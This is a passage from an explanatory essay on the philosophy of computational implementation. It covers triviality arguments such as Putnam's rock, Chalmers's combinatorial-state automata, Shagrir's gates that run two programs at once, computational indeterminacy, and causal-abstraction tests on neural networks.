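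This argument is much weaker for small programs that run briefly. The chooser needs only three steps to go from x to an answer. If each copying strip starts with one symbol, it will hold 13^3 = 2,197 symbols after three steps, and all thirteen together will hold 28,561, which would fit in a thin booklet. So someone could build a false umbrella chooser that met the definition for three steps. The size argument is strong for programs that have many parts and run for a long time, as any program for a mind presumably would.

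### A place for each part

Chalmers requires separate regions because without them a CSA is no harder to implement than a finite-state automaton. In the box with its single strip, we could count register x as holding 0.3 whenever the strip carries a record that stands for a whole state in which x holds 0.3. We could define the values of all thirteen components this way, including the leave sum. Each supposed component would be another way of sorting the same marks, and every rule would hold because the rules for whole states already did.

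Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, uses arithmetic to show that writing a state as a list adds nothing by itself. We can turn any list of whole numbers into a single number by using the entries as powers of the primes, so that [1, 2, 1] becomes 2^1 × 3^2 × 5^1 = 90. Factorising 90 gives back the list. A CSA therefore differs from an ordinary automaton only if it also places a requirement on the physical system.

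Requiring independent parts greatly reduces the number of rule tables that one system can fit. Three components with two values each have eight combined states, and there are 8^8 = 16,777,216 possible tables specifying which state follows each one. If we may label eight physical states however we like, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to do it, so one system could fit up to 40,320 tables. If each component must have its own region, we can choose only which region goes with which component and which state of each region counts as which value. That leaves 3! × 2^3 = 48 ways.

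Chalmers worries that his condition may be too strict. Computers with virtual memory move data around and track it with a pointer (a stored address), so a component of the program may have no fixed region. He suggests treating the machine as implementing a more complex CSA that includes the pointers, and then relating that CSA mathematically to the original program. Sprevak adds examples in which parts share a region at the same time. Radio signals of different frequencies can pass through the same space, and in a mercury delay line, an early form of computer memory, pulses travelled along the same path and differed only in their timing. The important requirement seems to be that the parts can vary independently, but Sprevak thinks nobody has yet explained in physical terms what this independence is.

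The condition may also be too weak, because it still allows the exploding records. No such system could exist in practice, but Chalmers is troubled that one is even logically possible. He considers accepting that something so vast would contain every computation, as the library in Jorge Luis Borges's story contains every possible book. But he would rather exclude these systems, since they seem to lack the right causal structure, and he suggests two clauses that might exclude them.

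A uniformity clause would require one causal mechanism to underlie each transition of the program. In the umbrella chooser, the same circuit turns 0.7 and 10 into 7.0, and 0.7 and 7 into 4.9. In the copying strips, only our labels make these results correct. A causal-relevance clause would again require the recorded states to make a difference to what the system does. Chalmers leaves both clauses for future work, and neither is easy to state. A strict uniformity clause might exclude real devices that multiply using a stored table with a separate entry for each pair of numbers. The prime tester is still a problem for the causal-relevance clause.

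### Neighbouring pieces of a rock

Sprevak also argues that requiring separate regions does not stop triviality arguments. We can choose as many neighbouring regions of a rock as the CSA has components, and use Putnam's method to label each region's successive states as the states of any automaton we like. Because the regions share borders, we can also label what happens there as signals passing between them. Under these labels, the rock as a whole goes through the transitions of the CSA. Sprevak adds that it would not be hard to give these transitions counterfactual force.

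Sprevak does not carry out that last step, which is the difficult one. Each region would have to respond correctly to every combination of states in the others, including combinations that never occur. According to Chalmers's size argument, a system without the right structure can do this only by keeping complete records of the past.

A defender of the rock could question that argument's assumption that a larger record needs a larger store. If a particle's position can vary continuously, a region might hold more information in ever finer decimal places without growing. But a kick, or even a stray photon, would destroy a record in the fiftieth decimal place, and a transition has to be reliable to count. So Sprevak has shown that the notion of an independent part needs more work, but not that a rock runs a complex CSA.

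Sprevak thinks that whether physical parts are independent depends on what they represent. If so, using independence to exclude the false cases requires some facts about meaning before we can say which program a brain runs. That would be awkward for anyone who hopes to work out a brain's beliefs from its causal structure.

Sprevak has two other complaints, which have less to do with rocks. One is that CSAs can't describe every kind of program without losing something important. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, keeps its data on a tape and its control states in a head that reads the tape. Chalmers translates it into a CSA by putting the squares of the tape and the state of the head into one list, which doesn't mark which entries are data and which are control. We could add marks, but Sprevak argues that other models would need different and incompatible additions.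 This matters in cognitive science, where researchers want to know how a brain does something as well as what it does. But it gives no reason to think that a rock runs these programs, because a system can lack a program's structure however we write the program down.

The other complaint is that Chalmers never says what a mapping is. If mappings depend on minds, or require mathematical objects to exist, then implementation is not the plain physical fact it seemed to be. The same worry applies to saying that a rock weighs two kilograms, since that also pairs a physical thing with a number. Sprevak accepts that the problem is general, but points out that Chalmers keeps meaning out of his account for a similarly general reason, which is that meaning is poorly understood.

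### Limits on the mapping

Other philosophers have tried to restrict which physical states we may group under one label. Rescorla, in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, reports that Peter Godfrey-Smith argued in 2009 for groupings that are natural rather than gerrymandered. One way to make this precise is to require that the grouped states be physically similar. In the umbrella chooser, the states that count as 0.3 might all be charges close to three units. In the box with the strip, the records that count as "the take sum is 5.6" have little in common except their label. A silicon Martian could still run the same program as a human if the Martian's own groupings were natural, since the similarity is required only within each system.

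It is hard to say how similar grouped states must be. Sprevak notes that a single state of an ordinary computer is often any one of several electrical signals, in different components and places. A better test might be whether the grouped states share a property that the next component responds to. A group of charges close to three units passes this test, because the multiplier reacts to the amount of charge. It would still pass if the charges were in different places, as long as the multiplier could reach them.

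A further limit, from computational complexity theory (the study of how much work calculations require), is that the mapping must not do the computing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the claim that a waterfall plays chess if we read moves from the water in a suitable way. If reading off the moves takes as much work as finding them without the waterfall, then the waterfall has contributed nothing. Manheim (2024), in *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, makes a similar point about the whole numbers. We can pair the first step of any program with 1, the second with 2, and so on, but only if someone has already worked out the steps.

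This test excludes the box that satisfied the counterfactuals. To read a cell of the real chooser, we only need to measure a charge and look up its value. To read the "leave" sum from the box's strip, we have to subtract the forecast of 0.3 from 1, multiply the result by 10, and add the product for rain, which is 0, so we are doing the chooser's calculation ourselves. The exploding records fail in the same way.

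A commenter on Manheim's post objected that a mapping is not an event, since nobody needs to write it down and it does not move anything in the rock. The commenter asked why a rock can't compute without anyone interpreting it if a brain can. But we can measure a mapping's complexity without anyone using it, by how much work the easiest method of reading off the states would take. Another commenter said that the test excludes some interpretations without telling us how to interpret a system objectively, and Manheim conceded that "refuting" was perhaps too strong a word. The test is also less decisive for small programs, because complexity theory mostly compares how the work grows as problems get larger, and simulating thirteen cells takes very little work.

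### Leaving implementation undefined, or letting the rock in

Rescorla doubts that anyone can define implementation in simpler terms, and he thinks science doesn't need such a definition, since biologists study viruses and physicists study forces without defining them that way. He says that a physical system implements a model when the model accurately describes it, including what it would do under other conditions. In his main example, an architect orders an elevator that fits a simple model with two floors, a door and four buttons. The engineer delivers a box that stays on one floor and has a red light that changes whenever the elevator in the model would change floors. In Rescorla's view, the box has the right pattern of causes but doesn't implement the model, because it never moves between floors.

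On Rescorla's account, Searle's wall fails to implement the elevator model because it can't travel between floors. But Rescorla admits that many models describe states only by their causal roles, and for these he relies on the other restrictions, including naturalness and Chalmers's separate components. He would also allow a model to mention what states represent. But if we described the umbrella chooser as "believing that there is a 30% chance of rain", the description would be accurate only if the circuit has beliefs, which is what we were trying to determine.

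In *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, Schweizer (2019) instead accepts that a bucket of water implements whatever program a brain does, but denies that this matters. The bucket would have a mind only if running the right program were enough for having one, and he thinks it isn't. He notes that geologists have no simple condition that makes a lump of rock a tectonic plate, and he sees no reason to expect one for minds. He thinks scientists should start with something that needs explaining, such as a person's ability to hold a conversation, and look for a program that fits both what the person says and how the brain works. If they can use the program to predict the next brain state, they can check whether that state follows. He replies "Yes, and so what?" to the objection that the bucket implements the same program.

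*Computation in Context* supports a similar tolerance with an example from the philosopher Gottlob Frege. A pile of playing cards is one pack or fifty-two cards, depending on what we choose to count. This doesn't make counting trivial, because once we have decided to count cards, the answer is no longer up to us. Similarly, once we have fixed a labelling, we can be wrong about which program a system runs. Putnam avoids error about the rock only because he could choose new labels for every program.

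This is a reasonable defence of using programs in brain science. It does little to help functionalists who think that having a mind consists in running a program, since Schweizer has given up that claim. He compares his view to Daniel Dennett's, on which beliefs and desires are useful for predicting behaviour but not objectively real. If Schweizer is right, a brain's causal structure can't fix its beliefs by fixing its program, because it doesn't fix its program.

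Functionalists therefore have good reason to keep Chalmers's stricter definition, even though it is unfinished. Under this definition a rock does run some programs, since every physical system implements a CSA with one state and most implement one with two. But to run a program like a brain's, a rock would need billions of regions that respond to one another as the program requires, including in combinations of states that never arise. A rock that merely recorded its past would almost immediately have to be larger than the universe. So a rock does not run a brain's program. An ordinary threshold box also does not run the umbrella chooser's program, because no part of the box holds the numbers 7, 5, 0 and 10.

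## Can a system that passes these tests run two different programs at once?

Although Chalmers's definition excludes the rock, it doesn't limit a system to one program. Shagrir accepts that very few objects could run a program as complex as a mind would need. But he argues that one device, with the same parts and the same voltages, can satisfy every strong conditional for two such programs of equal size at once. If a brain were like that, anyone working out its beliefs and desires from its program would first have to say which program they meant.

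### One gate, two truth tables

Shagrir's devices consist of logic gates, the basic components of digital computers. A gate takes 0s and 1s as inputs and outputs a 0 or a 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is. In an electronic gate, the 0s and 1s are ranges of voltage.

Gate P works with voltages from 0 to 10. Call a voltage low if it is under 2.5, middle if it is between 2.5 and 5, and high if it is above 5. P emits a high voltage when both inputs are high, a low voltage when both are low, and a middle voltage otherwise. To treat P as a logic gate, we have to decide which voltages count as 1. On what we can call the 5-volt reading, only high voltages do. On the 2.5-volt reading, middle and high voltages both do. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six cases cover everything:

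| Inputs to P | P emits | 5-volt reading | 2.5-volt reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

On the 5-volt reading P is an AND gate, and on the 2.5-volt reading it is an OR gate.

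The table covers any voltages someone might apply, including ones nobody ever applies, so the strong conditionals hold on both readings. Neither reading needs an arbitrary grouping like the one Putnam used for the rock. In gate P, a 1 is an unbroken range of one physical quantity, and the range is the same for each input, for the output and at every moment. A rule like Godfrey-Smith's, which requires grouped states to be physically similar, excludes neither reading.

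Unlike P, gate S emits a low voltage whenever at least one input is low. It emits a high voltage when both inputs are high, and a middle voltage otherwise. S is an AND gate on both readings, but its inputs and output can have different values on each. If both inputs are at 3 volts, S emits about 3 volts. This takes 0, 0 to 0 on the 5-volt reading and 1, 1 to 1 on the 2.5-volt reading, so one piece of hardware is running the same small program twice, on different data.

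Shagrir then connects gates in a row, with each gate after the first taking the previous gate's output and one new input. Four P gates compute four ANDs on one reading and four ORs on the other. We can't read them as AND-OR-AND-OR, because a reading has to use the same cut-off for every gate. The row S-P-S-P, however, computes four ANDs on the 5-volt reading and AND-OR-AND-OR on the 2.5-volt reading. Suppose the first gate receives 3 volts on each input, and the later gates receive new inputs of 1, 3 and 1 volts. Every gate then emits a middle voltage. On the 5-volt reading, every input and output is 0, so the answer is 0. On the 2.5-volt reading, the row computes 1 AND 1, then 1 OR 0, then 1 AND 1, then 1 OR 0, and the answer is 1.

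### Gates that turn a 1 into a 0

Shagrir says that with these and other gates an engineer could build a machine of any size that runs two programs with equal numbers of gates. His third example, gate Q, suggests that this is harder than it looks. Q outputs a high voltage when exactly one input is high, a low voltage when both are high, and a middle voltage otherwise. On the 5-volt reading it is an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Shagrir says that on the 2.5-volt reading it is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1.

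That is a mistake, because Q is not a NAND gate on the 2.5-volt reading. If both inputs are at 3 volts, they both count as 1 on that reading, so a NAND gate would have to emit less than 2.5 volts. Q emits a middle voltage, above 2.5. No other gate could be an XOR gate on the 5-volt reading and a NAND gate on the 2.5-volt reading either. With inputs of 3 and 7 volts, it would have to emit more than 5 volts to be the XOR gate and less than 2.5 volts to be the NAND gate.

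The same obstacle affects the NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. An input of 3 volts counts as 0 on the 5-volt reading and as 1 on the 2.5-volt reading, so the gate would have to emit more than 5 volts and less than 2.5 volts at the same time. Few useful programs work without a step like this. The umbrella chooser, for instance, has to switch off the answer "take" when leaving the umbrella gets a higher score.

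An engineer can get round the obstacle by dividing the range into four bands and letting each stand for a pair of digits:

| Volts | First digit | Second digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 to 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 to 7.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 7.5 to 10 | 1 | 1 |

One program uses the first digit on every wire and the other uses the second. The engineer can now choose any two gates and build a single device that acts as both. Shagrir allows gates with more than three stable ranges, so his general claim still holds. But the second program requires treating "2.5 to 5 volts or 7.5 to 10 volts" as one state. Shagrir says his construction doesn't group states with "or". This is true of P and S, but not once we need NOT gates on both readings and keep the same rule for every wire.

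The four-band grouping is much less arbitrary than Putnam's, because the gates respond reliably to the bands and the engineer can state the rule in advance. Someone who requires grouped states to be physically similar could reject it, since 3 volts and 8 volts count as the same digit even though 3 is closer to 6 than to 8. The engineer could avoid this objection by storing the second digit in another physical quantity, such as the signal's frequency. But then the two programs would use different properties of the wires, and the device would look more like an ordinary computer doing two jobs.

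### Two minds in one brain

Suppose the engineer writes the umbrella chooser's numbers in binary and builds the whole circuit from four-band gates. Table y holds its usual numbers on both digits. Register x holds 0.3 and 0.7 on the first digit, and 0.5 and 0.5 on the second, so the first program answers "leave" and the second answers "take". If 1 stands for "take", the output wire carries between 2.5 and 5 volts, which is 0 on the first digit and 1 on the second. The circuit therefore makes two different decisions about the same walk with the same voltages.

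Shagrir applies this to Chalmers's view that running the right kind of program is enough for having a mind. Suppose a machine runs such a program on gates with several stable ranges, chosen so that a second reading gives another program of the same complexity. If the second program is also of the right kind, then on this view the machine has two minds. The two programs might even be the same program in different states, as with gate S, so one machine could have the experience of a wholly red ball and the experience of a wholly blue one. These experiences would belong to separate minds, neither of which would have to be aware of the other, so neither mind would contradict itself. Shagrir admits that he has no proof, partly because nobody knows which programs are enough for a mind, but he thinks that the laws of nature allow such machines and that engineers could probably build them.

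*Can a Brain Possess Two Minds?* (2012) draws three consequences. The result creates problems about knowledge, undermines the assumption that a system's physical state determines its mental state, and casts doubt on the idea that computation can be the foundation for a science of the mind. The umbrella chooser illustrates the problem about knowledge. If a motor lifts the umbrella whenever the output passes 5 volts, the umbrella stays in the stand even though the second program has decided to take it. A mind in that position would be deluded about what its body was doing, and its decisions would have no effect on its body.

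Chalmers had considered the possibility of two minds and did not find it troubling, since we would naturally expect two minds if a powerful computer one day ran two artificial minds at once. He suggests that mental properties belong to a pair, a physical system and one automaton that it implements. He uses the same idea against Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols to produce sensible replies. Searle argued that the man understands nothing, so running a program is not enough for understanding. Chalmers answers that the room contains two causal organisations, one in the man's brain and one among the marks on paper, and that we should expect a separate mind for each.

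The idea of pairs removes the contradiction between the red ball and the blue one. But it is less reassuring than the example of a computer running two programs, because such a computer normally keeps them in different parts of its memory, while every wire in Shagrir's machine belongs to both programs. Chalmers can reply that sharing wires makes no difference to whether each program's strong conditionals hold, and on his definition he is right. But then a brain's causal structure would give us a list of programs, each perhaps with its own beliefs, and the question "what does this brain believe?" would be incomplete until we had named one of them.

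### Choosing the grouping in advance

Scheutz's remedy is to fix the grouping of physical states before asking which programs a system runs. In *Do Walls Compute After All?* (1998), Scheutz had already used a construction like Putnam's against the philosopher Jack Copeland's account of implementation. Copeland required a labelling of the system to support counterfactuals and not to depend on a record of a past run. Scheutz argued that almost any object could still meet this definition for any finite automaton, and concluded that nobody yet had an adequate account.

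Scheutz's 2001 theory, as Shagrir describes it, adds two conditions. First, an object implements a program only relative to a standard physical theory, such as the theory of electrical circuits, that already sorts physical states into types. Second, the object implements only automata that are no more complex than its characteristic automaton, which captures its whole causal structure under that sorting. Roughly, an automaton meets this condition if every system that implements the characteristic automaton must also implement it. A rock might run a complex program if we sort its quantum states cleverly, but relative to a theory of larger objects it runs only simple programs.

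These conditions don't exclude Shagrir's gates. The characteristic automaton of gate P is a gate with three values, and anything that follows its table also follows the AND and OR tables, as the columns above show. So P still implements both. Shagrir also thinks functionalists aren't entitled to Scheutz's first condition. A computer scientist can choose a physical theory based on what engineers want from a machine, but a functionalist who chose a finer or coarser theory for brains because brains have minds would be assuming what functionalism is meant to explain.

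One could go further and say that a system runs only its characteristic automaton. P would then run one program, the three-valued one, and the question "AND or OR?" would not arise. Shagrir calls this rule ad hoc, because people would lose the minds we take them to have if some of their neurons turned out to have three stable levels instead of two. The rule seems more principled than he allows, since the three-valued table contains everything in the other two. But it is a problem for functionalists, who want a human and a silicon Martian to have the same mind despite differences in detail. Under this rule, one extra stable level in the Martian's parts would be enough to give them different minds.

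### What the gate is for

Most people's first thought is to look at what the engineer has connected to P. If P's output drives a motor that starts at 2.5 volts, it is natural to say P is working as an OR gate.

Shagrir agrees that looking at inputs and outputs settles which program a system runs in some cases. But another machine could have an arm that stays still below 2.5 volts, moves a little between 2.5 and 5, and moves a lot above that. We could count only the large movements as movement, or both the large and small ones, so we face the same choice at the arm as at the gate. Defining inputs and outputs by their physical make-up would remove the choice, but then a robot with metal arms could never run the same program as a person with arms of flesh. Functionalists would also be relying on behaviour to distinguish programs that were supposed to differ inside.

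Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who holds that computing is a job that certain mechanisms have, proposes that we settle which program counts by asking how the mechanism interacts with its immediate surroundings. For an ordinary computer these might be the keyboard and the display, and for a brain the sensory receptors and the muscle fibres. Shagrir replies with a dilemma. If the surroundings determine which of several programs counts towards having a mind, then the program alone is not enough for a mind. If the surroundings are part of the program, we must describe them either by function, which makes them ambiguous too, or physically, which makes the metal arm a problem again.

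Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, test Piccinini's proposal on a circuit that follows the same rule as P, with ranges of 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 5 to 6 volts. The circuit moves a robot's arm by less than 45 degrees, by 45 to 90, or by more than 90. Recording every voltage and movement would not reveal whether the circuit computes AND or OR, since both descriptions predict the same movements. Piccinini answers that a computing system usually performs its "maximal task", the one that uses all the differences among its inputs and outputs, which would make the circuit a three-valued gate. Fresco and colleagues object that real devices often do less than they could. For example, a processor's arithmetic unit typically has more inputs than any one of its jobs needs.

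One proposal is to look further into a system's surroundings to decide which function it computes. For example, a hypothetical plankton has two light receptors. It drifts when both are dark, swims upward when both receive bright light, and swims sideways in all other cases. If the plankton is looking for food near the surface, it needs to swim up, which it does only when both receptors are brightly lit, so its visual system computes AND. If it is getting away from competitors, any swimming will do, and any light is enough to start it, so the system computes OR. On this view, the same animal can compute different functions in different contexts without any physical change.

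The example is invented, and a supporter of Piccinini can describe it more simply: the plankton has one rule with three outcomes, and the rule helps it in two ways. But if we accept Fresco and colleagues' interpretation, two brains with exactly the same internal causes and effects could run different programs because they had evolved to solve different problems.

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, think that no appeal to a system's surroundings can single out one computation. The strong form of their theorem is Putnam's original claim. Their case rests on the modest form, which is only that some sufficiently complex systems run more than one program at a time. They consider this form uncontroversial, and gate P is enough to illustrate it.

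Hemmo and Shenker trace the theorem to statistical mechanics, which relates the behaviour of large objects to that of their particles. A system's microstate is its exact physical condition, and a macrostate is a set of microstates that share some feature. One instrument may sort microstates by volume and another by voltage, and there are infinitely many other sortings. They hold that all the sortings are equally real and that people notice the ones their bodies happen to be sensitive to. Connecting a computer to an instrument doesn't select one sorting, because the instrument is also a physical system whose states can be sorted in many ways, and the same is true of whatever reads the instrument.

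The regress argues convincingly that surroundings need not always settle which program a system runs, but it is weaker against particular cases. To maintain that the umbrella chooser runs both programs once the motor and the street outside are included, someone would have to find two consistent readings of everything the umbrella touches, and rain has no pair of voltages to reinterpret. Hemmo and Shenker's own solution is to identify kinds of mental state with kinds of physical state, so that physics alone determines which states matter. This means giving up functionalism, since the silicon Martian could then not have a human's pain.

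### Indeterminacy in real neurons

Philosophers now call cases like these "computational indeterminacy". Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, use the term for a system that could be computing several functions when there is no fact about which one it is computing. The term covers both doubt about which voltages belong together, as in Shagrir's gates, and doubt about which group to call 1 when everyone agrees on the groups.

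Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, mostly study the second kind. Their gate G emits 1.0 to 1.5 volts when both inputs are in that range, and 0.2 to 0.7 volts otherwise. If the higher range means "true", G computes AND, and if the lower range does, it computes OR. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950. Some functions, such as NOT, avoid this ambiguity because exchanging the 0s and 1s leaves them unchanged. They become rare as the number of inputs grows, from 4 of the 16 functions with two inputs to one in 65,536 of those with five. Piccinini considers this kind harmless, since a change of names doesn't alter how a system works or what it can do.

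Shagrir thinks it can matter for explanation. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, he imagines a gate of this sort connected to touch sensors and a robotic arm in two different ways. If high voltages stand for pressure on the arm's gripping surface, the gate detects pressure on either side, and OR explains the movement. If low voltages stand for pressure, the same gate detects pressure on both sides at once, and AND explains it. He concludes that what the voltages represent determines which function the gate computes, a view he defends at length in *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022). He is arguing against the philosopher Frances Egan, who thinks theories of computation need mathematical content but no content about things like pressure. If Shagrir is right, we can't discover what a brain's states represent by first finding its program, because finding the program already requires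 knowing what they represent.

Curtis-Trudel has a less demanding answer, that a system runs several programs only relative to different labelling schemes, and runs just one under any given scheme. This is true of gate P, which is an AND gate and nothing else once we fix the cut-off at 5 volts, but it leaves open whether anything in a brain makes one cut-off the right one. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that scientists can choose between computational descriptions of a brain for good reasons, using the same methods they use to confirm physical hypotheses.

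Neuroscientists have done something like this with a locust neuron that detects approaching objects and helps start the insect's escape. The neuron combines a signal related to how large the object looks with one related to how fast its image is growing. Fresco and colleagues describe the junction where the signals meet as adding voltages. Adding the logarithms of two numbers is a way of multiplying the numbers. For example, the logarithms of 100 and 1,000 are 2 and 3, and their sum, 5, is the logarithm of the product, 100,000. So the junction adds if its voltages stand for the quantities themselves and multiplies if they stand for the quantities' logarithms.

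Fabrizio Gabbiani's group found that simple sums of the two quantities did not fit the neuron's firing rates. They also found evidence that the branches leading to the junction compress signals roughly logarithmically, and that the part where the neuron starts to fire reverses the compression. They concluded that the neuron as a whole multiplies. Fresco and colleagues accept this but maintain that the junction by itself remains indeterminate, because another structure connected to it could use the sum. They speculate that brains widely use one piece of tissue for several purposes, and offer this as a hypothesis to test.

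The locust neuron example involves unclear names, not the overlapping voltage ranges that the two-minds argument depends on. Shagrir's gates are constructed devices, and he does not claim that neurons work like them. He allows that physical systems may often run only one program of a given complexity. A neuron's spikes leave little room for a third range, since they all reach about the same height, although firing rates and the voltages in a neuron's branches vary more smoothly. To find a second program in a human brain, researchers would have to show that cells respond to the same signals with different cut-offs, and that enough of them do so, in a consistent pattern, to make up a second program as complex as the first.

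## Can interventions on the parts settle which program is running?

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units, arranged in layers, that learns a task from examples. Researchers can read the value of any unit, change it, and run the network again. Nobody can control the voltage of every cell in a living brain this way. If interventions on the parts can settle which program a system runs, we should be able to see this in these networks.

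The theory behind such experiments, causal abstraction, is the current formal version of the requirement that an implementation must support counterfactuals. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, offer it as an account of implementation itself. They treat both the physical system and the program as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for each that gives its value from the values of others. To intervene on a variable is to override its rule, for example by holding it at a chosen value. One map, τ, turns states of the system into states of the program. Another, ω, turns interventions on the system into interventions on the program. The program describes the system if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

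τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the system, H is the program, and Run gives the final values of a model's variables. Intervening on the system, letting it run and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention first and then running the program.

Chalmers's combinatorial-state automata fit this scheme, with their components as the variables. The program can also be less detailed than the system. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) derives such programs by leaving out variables, merging variables, and merging values. In the umbrella chooser, we can leave out the products and the fixed table y, merge the two cells of register x into a single chance of rain, and merge all charges close to three units into the value 0.3. That leaves four variables: the chance of rain, the take sum, the leave sum and the answer.

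### Copying a value from one run into another

The standard test is the interchange intervention, in which an experimenter copies an internal value from one run into another. Suppose an engineer runs the umbrella chooser on a forecast of 0.5 and records the charge in the cell that holds the leave sum. The engineer then runs it on 0.3 and sets that cell to the recorded charge just before the selector acts.

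| Run | Take sum | Leave sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast 0.3 | 5.6 | 7.0 | leave |
| Forecast 0.5 | 6.0 | 5.0 | take |
| Forecast 0.3, leave sum copied from 0.5 | 5.6 | 5.0 | take |

The program predicts "take" for the last run, because 5.6 is more than 5.0, and the circuit does output "take". No forecast could produce these two sums together, so the test puts the circuit in a state it never enters by itself.

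*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that researchers usually score a system by the proportion of interchange interventions in which it does what the program predicts, but a high score can mislead. The only internal state that matters in the threshold box is whether the forecast was above 5/12. Suppose someone claims that this state is the leave sum. If we copy it from one run into another, the box gives the answer for the first run's forecast. With eleven possible forecasts there are 121 pairs of runs, and the box matches the program in 115 of them, so it scores 95% even though it has no leave sum.

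The box fails on only six pairs. For example, if we copy the state from a run on 0.4 into a run on 0.6, the program compares 6.2 with 6.0 and answers "take", but the box answers "leave". The box would also fail under the formal theory, because a state with two values can't represent a sum with eleven possible values, but the score depends only on the answers.

### Values spread over several units

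Trained networks rarely keep one value in one unit, but a program can still describe them. Suppose an engineer rebuilds the umbrella chooser so that one cell holds the total of the take and leave sums and another holds take minus leave. On a forecast of 0.3 these cells hold 12.6 and −1.4, and the selector answers "take" whenever the second is positive. No cell holds the leave sum, but it equals half the difference between the two cells, which is 7.0. To change the leave sum to 5.0 and keep the take sum at 5.6, the engineer writes 10.6 and 0.6 into the cells, and the circuit answers "take", as the original circuit would after the same change.

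Geiger and colleagues call this kind of redescription a translation. It recodes the system's states one to one as values of new variables. On their account, a system implements a program if the program is a causal abstraction of some translation of the system, provided the translation comes from a suitable class. They leave open which class is suitable.

Their main example is a task that psychologists give to children and apes. The participant sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the relation within each pair (same or different) matches. An obvious program compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. In earlier experiments, Geiger and other colleagues could not match this program's variables to groups of units in a network that had learned the task. They succeeded after rotating the activations of a layer. A rotation is a linear map, so it builds each new variable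 by adding and subtracting multiples of the old ones, like the total and difference in the rebuilt chooser.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the translation can be any one-to-one recoding of a layer. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

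1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different states in every layer.
3. Every layer has states that lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in the right order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The result covers only interventions that use values some input could have produced, as interchange interventions do.

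The proof first recodes the states that a layer can reach without intervention, so that each new variable has a different value for each state. Every variable then fully records how the network got there, so we can read from it the value the algorithm's variable should have. Interchange interventions create combinations of values that match none of these states. The recoding assigns each such combination to a state that the layer would never otherwise enter, chosen because it leads to the output the algorithm requires. There are always enough spare states, because activations are real numbers, and there are far more of those than inputs.

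This is very close to the threshold box with its strip of paper. The second assumption plays the same role as Chalmers's input memory, and the fifth is Putnam's condition that the object must behave correctly. Chalmers's size argument doesn't apply, because a real number with unlimited precision can hold a record of any length, and because the new variables don't occupy separate regions. Each variable is a way of sorting the states of a whole layer. So Putnam's weaker claim, that the right behaviour is enough for running every suitable program, is again a problem for the formal theory that was meant to rule it out.

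Actual computers round their numbers, so the theorem strictly concerns idealised networks. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained maps on real networks, comparing linear maps with a flexible non-linear one, a second neural network built to be reversible. On the two-pairs task, in a network with three layers of sixteen units, linear maps scored well for the obvious program in the early layers and much worse in the third. The non-linear map scored nearly perfectly in every layer, and it passed 80% even on untrained networks with random settings.

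The result for language models was starker. The models had to supply the recipient's name at the end of sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million adjustable numbers, only the two largest learned the task. The proposed program checks the order in which the names appear. The non-linear map scored 100% for untrained models of every size. Since an untrained model can't do the task, the map must have learned it, which is the fault Aaronson found in the chess-playing waterfall.

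Such maps do not always turn up in practice. One program for the two-pairs task keeps a copy of the first object and works out the answer from there, and no map scored much above 50% for it. Sutter and colleagues suspect their map was too small, because it could reach 99% on a set of only 1,000 training examples. Geiger and colleagues describe the maps in these experiments as strikingly hard to find, but this is true mainly of that program.

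In the most telling experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to run one program and others to run a second program that always gives the same answer. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. The first program checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then joins the results with "or". The second checks whether the first or last pair matches, then joins that result to the middle pair's with "and". The training rewarded networks for responding correctly to interchange interventions. In the trained layer, the right program scored perfectly with linear maps, while its rival scored only about 75% or 65%. With non-linear maps, both programs scored almost perfectly, so an experimenter who allowed every map would have missed the difference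 between the networks.

### Rival programs in a tiny network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small enough that they could list every possible explanation of its behaviour.

They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR when the rest is removed. They found 85, which allowed 45,543 readings of their units as logic gates, an average of 535.8 per circuit, not counting readings that differed only by swapping 0 and 1. Then they started from two candidate programs and looked for sets of units that matched the programs' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each program.

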